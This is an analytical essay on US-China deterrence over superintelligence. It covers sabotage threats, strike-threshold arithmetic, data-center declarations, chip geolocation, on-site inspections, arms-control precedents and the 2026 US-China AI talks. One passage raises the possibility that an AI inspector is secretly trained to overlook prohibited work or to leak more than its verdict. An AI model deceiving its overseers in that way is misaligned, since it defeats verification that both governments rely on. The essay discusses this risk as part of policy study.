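Mazarr bases his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Even with very capable AI, people would need time to test its scientific ideas and build factories for its inventions. No single moment would then bring strategic defeat, and neither country would have to choose between attacking and submitting. Mazarr worries more about a series of separate crises, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen or an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, which bombing a rival's data centers would not prevent.

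Under his proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also gather the best intelligence it could and keep investing in AI so that it never fell far behind. Above all, it would become more resilient by hiding, dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure and by preparing the rest of society to keep working through disruptions. A potential attacker would have to expect retaliation by many means.

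Frelinger and Mueller follow the same Cold War precedent in their AGI Rideout strategy. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, instead of launching missiles at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller would strengthen the AI ecosystem and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and they do not intend to slow it down or win the race.

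These measures change different parts of the strike model. Hardening and dispersal reduce the chance that an attack works, while assured retaliation increases the harm the attacker would suffer. Defenses against AI-enabled weapons reduce the loss a state has to fear. If that loss falls from 100 to 50, the threshold for a strike that works 80% of the time doubles from 12.5% to 25%.

Defenses can frighten a rival too, and that fear led to the ABM Treaty. If the country with the best AI also learned to defeat everyone else's AI-enabled weapons, its rivals might think it was preparing to dominate them. To reassure them, it would have to choose defenses that did not threaten their nuclear deterrents.

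Mazarr's proposal also contains a conflict, because he wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same and both succeeded at hiding, neither would get the knowledge that is supposed to keep it calm. Both countries would also have to get through the dangerous period before their defenses were complete. Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress makes these problems easier to accept, but he concedes that a single profound threshold could change everything.

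Reassurance might lower the perceived chance of ruin directly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive advantage from AI against its adversaries. This would be very difficult if they were already sure that it would gain such an advantage and use it against them. If they were uncertain, smaller commitments might keep them below the point at which they would start a war. With the model's 12.5% threshold for a strike, persuading a rival that the chance of ruin is 10% instead of 20% would be enough to prevent one.

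Delaney doubts that any promise made beforehand could bind a country that no longer had to fear anyone. A possible exception is a promise built into the AI itself, whose specification would forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block the creation of any AI without the same rule. The American government might not want to accept such a strict limit on itself, and rivals would need a way to check that the AI had the rule. Even a perfect promise would not reassure a country that feared an AI nobody controlled.

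### Whether a developer would hold back

Premise 4 requires developers to expect sabotage and change their plans because of it. There is little sign of this so far. Mazarr reports that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and that most Chinese experts do not see a profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Companies continue to build enormous data centers in plain view. MAIM permits large data centers, so building them does not prove that the threat of sabotage would fail to deter a real bid for superintelligence.

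It is also unclear who would have to be deterred. Delaney treats the United States as a single actor for simplicity, while acknowledging that private companies make many of the key decisions. A chief executive may worry about losing a data center but give too little weight to a war that would harm everyone. Delaney expects the government to take a larger role if China begins serious sabotage, but by then deterrence would already have failed once.

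Under Delaney's estimates of 70%, 60% and 60% for the three steps of the forecast, much depends on the American response. Multiplying these estimates along each branch gives the probability of each of the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be left almost powerless | 30% |
| China expects this but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
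| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

MAIM works as forecast only in the last row. The row above it is the most worrying, because China has carried out serious sabotage and the United States continues anyway. War need not follow, but a major war would be most likely to start there. On these figures, the United States continues after serious sabotage two times out of five.

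The steps also affect one another. Delaney points out that China will be less likely to sabotage American AI if it expects fierce retaliation. The United States may disbelieve Chinese threats because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

One reader of Delaney's review put the chance that China would fear American AI enough to sabotage it at 90%, and the chance that the United States would not escalate severely at 70%. The reader thought low-level sabotage was about 95% likely but direct strikes only about 20% likely. Multiplying the first two figures by each of the others gives roughly 60% for a regime of hacking and other mild sabotage, and 13% for one that includes direct strikes. Another reader doubted that aging Communist Party leaders would be sure enough of the danger to risk a war, since Chinese technology executives would keep telling them that China was only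 slightly behind.

The disagreement about Chinese leaders points to a problem for both premises. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what could lead states to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Sabotage deterrence requires leaders to hold that belief, because otherwise nobody would take the threat seriously. Delaney lists raising China's concern about superintelligence among the steps a supporter of MAIM should favor, but the same concern would make Chinese leaders more willing to strike.

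### What players do in exercises

Researchers have no historical cases to study, so they have used games to explore how governments might behave. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies in a race to develop AI. Its developers found that when governments in the game believe they are falling behind, they sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers have become more concerned about this over time. The summary does not give a frequency, so it shows that players find preemption plausible but not how likely it is.

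*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a more detailed exercise that RAND ran six times. Participants advised an imaginary American president. They first heard that China had begun a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company believed it had already achieved AGI and wanted government support.

The participants' advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected it to give a lasting advantage to the first country to develop it gave more weight to options that could help American AI but might destabilize relations with China. They also favored a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Participants who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding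 with it.

These exercises are limited because the players know that nobody will die, and the designers decide what the players are told and how much time they have. The RAND participants advised only the American side, so they could not show how Chinese leaders would respond. Still, the participants disagreed sharply after hearing the same reports, which suggests that the same Chinese data center could lead one president to negotiate and another to prepare a strike. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a claim to have reached AGI was true and whether the advantage would last. To judge this for a Chinese project, the government would need information from inside the project that satellites cannot supply.

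## Opening sites to a rival through declarations and inspections

With the owner's consent, inspectors could obtain the inside information that a state must otherwise get from spies. If rivals could agree on inspections, premises 1 and 2 would depend less on luck and stolen documents.

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, describes a possible agreement in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. AI companies would keep records that nobody could alter undetected. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and request access to a site when something did not match. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of the other's progress. Daley assumes that both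 would want this arrangement, but a country that expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly may not.

### Declarations, location checks and inspections

The simplest measure is a declaration in which each state lists its data centers above an agreed size, with their owners, power capacity and numbers of chips. This would support premise 1 even if the rival distrusted the list, because any large site the rival found that was missing from it would be a violation. Nuclear arms treaties have used such exchanges for decades, but the United States and China have announced none for data centers. A declaration would not show what the sites were computing, and a cheating state would leave out the sites that mattered most.

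A rival could check part of the list by locating the chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometers of the server. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. Using several servers in different places can narrow the region, though not to a single building. This would also support premise 1 by making it harder to move declared chips to a secret site.

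Hendrycks and colleagues call adding location features to chips a tame technical problem. By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Location checks would miss chips without the feature and smuggled chips whose owners kept them offline. China would also have to add the feature to Huawei's chips, but it is suspicious of the idea. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "back doors" in a chip made for the Chinese market.

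Human inspectors could support premise 2. Inside a data center, they could count the chips, see how they were connected, attach power probes and compare the operator's logs with the work it had declared. On-site inspection is routine in nuclear arms control, but the tools for recognizing AI training have been tested in little more than simulations and small laboratory trials. Inspectors would miss work done between visits or at another site. A permitted training run could also pass inspection and turn out to be dangerous because of a better algorithm. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without another training run. Inspectors would also be too late if they discovered a forbidden run only after the developer had copied the finished model.

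Human inspectors also remember what they see, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was creating a forbidden kind of model. This too would support premise 2, and it might make inspections easier to accept. It is the least mature of the measures, and its proponents call it speculative. Daley cites research that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but notes that this does not show the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Both countries would also have to trust the AI, though its builders might have trained it to overlook certain work or leak more than its verdict, and the host might feed it false logs.

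For undeclared sites, an agreement could allow challenge inspections, in which one state demands quick access to a building it suspects. These would support premise 1. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but no member has ever requested one, so the legal model is mature but untested. They would suit data centers fairly well. An operator can stop a program in seconds, but it would struggle to remove 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment before inspectors arrived. Challenge inspections would still miss any site nobody suspected.

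### Why inspections can be dangerous

States rarely agree to inspections, even though inspections cost far less than an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with two requirements. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch a cheater, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by arming itself, than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states cannot make a deal.

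Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the first state will comply if:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by having a deal, and it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

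Suppose S is 100, G is 500 and k is 5. The table shows how good the monitoring has to be.

| Chance that one period of secret work succeeds | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 94% |

The faster a cheater could succeed, the closer the monitoring has to be, which makes any agreement about an intelligence recursion harder to reach. Suppose a state can safely allow its rival enough access for a 60% chance of detecting secret work, and that more access would tempt the rival to exploit what it learned. A deal is then possible if secret work has a 5% or 10% chance of success, but not if it has a 20% chance.

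The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always find a level of monitoring that supported a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The obstacle to a deal is therefore the other information that inspectors might learn.

Iraq shows how harmful this obstacle can be. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The agency that hid the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors needed to search presidential palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

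Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance without inspectors. Aircraft limits were harder to monitor because factories that made commercial planes could quickly switch to military ones. Inspections might have solved this, but Britain feared they would expose how small its stocks of war material had become. A frontier data center is as hard to hide as a battleship, but it can switch between harmless and dangerous work faster than any aircraft factory could switch between commercial and military planes.

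Negotiators have sometimes agreed on inspections that protect secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed only more limited inspections. At one production plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. This is the best precedent for an AI that reports only a verdict, although a missile has physical features that a sensor can recognize, and a dangerous computation may have no comparable features.

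Other scholars blame domestic politics for the scarcity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements largely because the monitoring both states would accept is too weak to satisfy the hawks. Their theory explains the cases they study well, but an agreement can also fail when monitoring is good enough, if one country prefers to race.

### What a list of data centers would give away

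An agreement on AI would involve several kinds of information, some much more sensitive than others. The table applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to each.

| Information | What it would help confirm | How a rival could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Location and power capacity of each site | That no large site is missing | To plan an attack |
| Number and type of chips at each site | That chip sales match known sites | To estimate how much computing the country could mobilize |
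| Record of how heavily the chips were used | That the developer declared its large training runs | To learn the pace of experiments and find weak points |
| Code and commands | That the work was permitted | To copy the developer's methods |

Declaring locations would reveal little about the United States, whose largest sites are already in public databases, and more about China. Coe and Vaynman expect a country with a free press and privately run sites to accept inspections more easily, because inspections would expose fewer of its secrets. But Daley notes that even in the United States, the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so an inspector checking commercial training could learn about military work.

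Information can also become more revealing after a state shares it. Daley warns that a series of bare compliance reports could expose the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images, hiring data and publications. A rival could keep the reports and study them years later with better AI, and a careful government would have to consider that risk before agreeing to provide them.

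The order in which states share information also matters, because a list of sites without inspections could be worse than no list. In the earlier strike model, with an expected loss of 100 from a rival's success and 10 from a war, a state whose attack had a 50% chance of working would attack if it put the chance of ruin above 20%. A state that put it at 15% would hold back. If a declaration then gave that state enough detail to raise its attack's chance of working to 80%, the threshold would fall to 12.5% and it would attack. Inspections that lowered its estimate of the chance of ruin to 5% would prevent the attack.

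MAIM's proponents want rivals to be able to disable each other's data centers, so they might welcome an exchange of locations. But a government deciding whether to sign would see the added vulnerability to attack as a drawback.

### Open Skies and the test-ban dispute

Hendrycks and colleagues write that their approach of mutual observation "echoes the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty", which let members fly unarmed planes over one another's territory at short notice. The planes carried approved sensors and officials from the observed country, and members shared the images. President Eisenhower first proposed such flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected them as espionage. NATO members and former Warsaw Pact countries revived the idea after the Cold War and signed the treaty in 1992. It took effect in 2002, and members made more than 1,500 flights under it.

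The United States withdrew from the treaty in November 2020, after accusing Russia of illegally restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using the images to help plan attacks on infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Whether or not this was true, flights meant to reassure both sides had become a reason for fear. Russia withdrew in December 2021, and the treaty remains in force among the other members.

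Open Skies is a limited precedent for data centers because its cameras recorded what was visible from the air, which commercial satellites already show for large AI sites. A rival that relied on similar flights over data centers would still not know what the chips were doing. The United States could leave the treaty without losing much intelligence because it had excellent satellites.

The dispute over a nuclear test ban is closer to the problem of premise 2. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so checking a suspicious tremor would require visiting the site. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, not a technical calculation. The two governments also disagreed about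 inspection procedures and treaty language.

A similar quota for data centers would achieve little without good intelligence. If one of 200 suspicious buildings hid a data center, seven random inspections would have a 3.5% chance of finding it, and three would have a 1.5% chance. If spies could narrow the list to 20 buildings, the chances would rise to 35% and 15%. In this example, better intelligence matters far more than having seven inspections instead of three. The depth of access matters too, and *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) considers it alongside the number of inspection mechanisms when comparing arms agreements.

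The negotiators never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside. It didn't ban underground tests, which both superpowers continued for more than 25 years. Governments negotiating over AI could make the same compromise by limiting the size of data centers, which satellites can estimate, without restricting what the data centers compute.

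Daley describes how such disputes can reinforce themselves. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter inspections, which makes the first country more afraid of spying. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but they relied on the assumptions most favorable to a cheater. Opponents of an AI agreement could argue the same way about every imaginable method of hiding a training run.

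Daley recommends slowing this cycle by jointly testing inspection tools before governments commit to positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for a comprehensive nuclear test ban, but its work took two decades. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin with unofficial exercises.

### Whether threats can win transparency

MIRI objects that threatening sabotage to win inspections is circular, since a state needs inspections to make the threats credible. It also warns that any access gained by coercion would need very close scrutiny before anyone could trust it.

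Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with steps each state can take alone and develop into international verification. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI programs, and military hackers prepare to disrupt them, because that is their job even when little is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments will rush to build a verification system without a strong reason, and they expect the danger of sabotage to provide one. They add that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt on development unless they could detect and stop violations.

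This answer breaks part of the circle, since a state needs much less evidence to demand an inspection than to justify an attack. In the earlier example of 50 large sites, a flagged site had a 16% chance of being dangerous. The state could ask to inspect it and would learn something even from a refusal. If owners of dangerous sites refuse 90% of the time and owners of harmless sites refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of danger to 63%. If owners of harmless sites instead refuse half the time to protect their secrets, it rises only to 26%.

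Partial information can start declarations and inspections if owners of harmless sites have little reason to refuse, but the threat of sabotage gives them a reason. An owner that expects an attack will suspect inspectors of choosing the targets, much as Saddam Hussein suspected inspectors of helping his enemies. A threat would work better if it came with a believable promise to spare any site that passed inspection, and with procedures that protected secrets. The two sides would have to negotiate these terms, so coercion might bring a rival into talks without producing an agreement.

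### Red lines on chips and large clusters

MIRI's proposal to draw the red line at chip production or large clusters would avoid much of this problem, because it would stop developers before inspectors had to tell an intelligence recursion from ordinary research.

The history of arms control supports this approach. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear bomb material with a ban on turning it into weapons. The material comes from a few large, slow plants, while assembling a weapon is a small, quick job that a state could hide at many military bases. Advanced chips resemble the material because they come from a few enormous factories, while a recursion resembles the assembly because it could begin inside any suitable data center with no outward change.

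Visibility of this kind means giving up useful technology. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made mechanized armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. No government would have accepted the economic loss. Similarly, governments would accept losing useful AI under MIRI's line only if they thought the danger was very large.

Carrying out the proposal would also be more expensive now than when MIRI made it in April 2025. At the rate Epoch AI has measured, the largest site's computing capacity has grown about sevenfold since then. If governments set a ceiling at the April 2025 level, companies would have to shut down or break up data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars. A limit on each site's size could lead developers to spread their chips over more sites, so an agreement would need a limit on total capacity as well.

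The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American research organization, objects to counting and capping altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons, and that the United States and China are competing over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. Talent is hard to cap, but states can count physical things such as chip factories and computing power, so the objection is weaker against MIRI's proposal than against an attempt to limit AI capability directly. The best argument against MIRI's limit is that better algorithms would gradually let developers do more with the permitted chips.

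### Leaving laboratories less secure

A state could try to reassure a rival without negotiating by keeping its AI companies' defenses below Security Level 5 on RAND's scale, a limit Delaney suggests to supporters of MAIM. Cyberattacks would then remain effective, so a worried rival would be less likely to use missiles.

Opening sites to a rival risks theft, because a spy who can observe a project may also be able to copy its model. Delaney points out that theft could prevent a dangerous lead. If a lagging country could steal the leader's models well into an intelligence explosion, it might never fall far enough behind to need sabotage, although it would also need enough computing power to use them. The leading country would then be paying to develop its rival's AI.

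How much a laboratory would lose by limiting its security depends on the level at which it stops. RAND intends Level 4 to withstand most ordinary operations by leading state hackers and Level 5 to withstand their highest-priority ones, so a laboratory at Level 4 would not be open to every criminal. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want model weights strongly protected to keep them from terrorists, and once a model is stolen, its protection depends on the thief's security.

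Weak security is also a poor substitute for inspection. A laboratory cannot choose which spies get in or what they take, and a rival cannot be sure the weakness will last. If the rival stops finding anything alarming, the work may be harmless, or the laboratory may have quietly improved its defenses.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held one round of official AI talks in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*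 (Stanciuc, 2026).

Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments then announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

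On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

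The governments have announced nothing about data centers. Neither country has to declare a site, admit an inspector or let the other locate its chips. The incident channel does not make data centers visible either, because each side learns only what the other chooses to report. It could still help with premise 5, because the two governments could talk before deciding that they were under attack if a training run failed mysteriously or an AI system attacked a foreign network.

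Countries can set up a channel of this kind before they agree on inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, when they still could not agree on how to inspect underground nuclear tests. The planned exchange on testing models may matter more for verification, since it could give American and Chinese experts a shared way to describe what a dangerous model can do. They would still need to agree on how to recognize such a model in each other's data centers.
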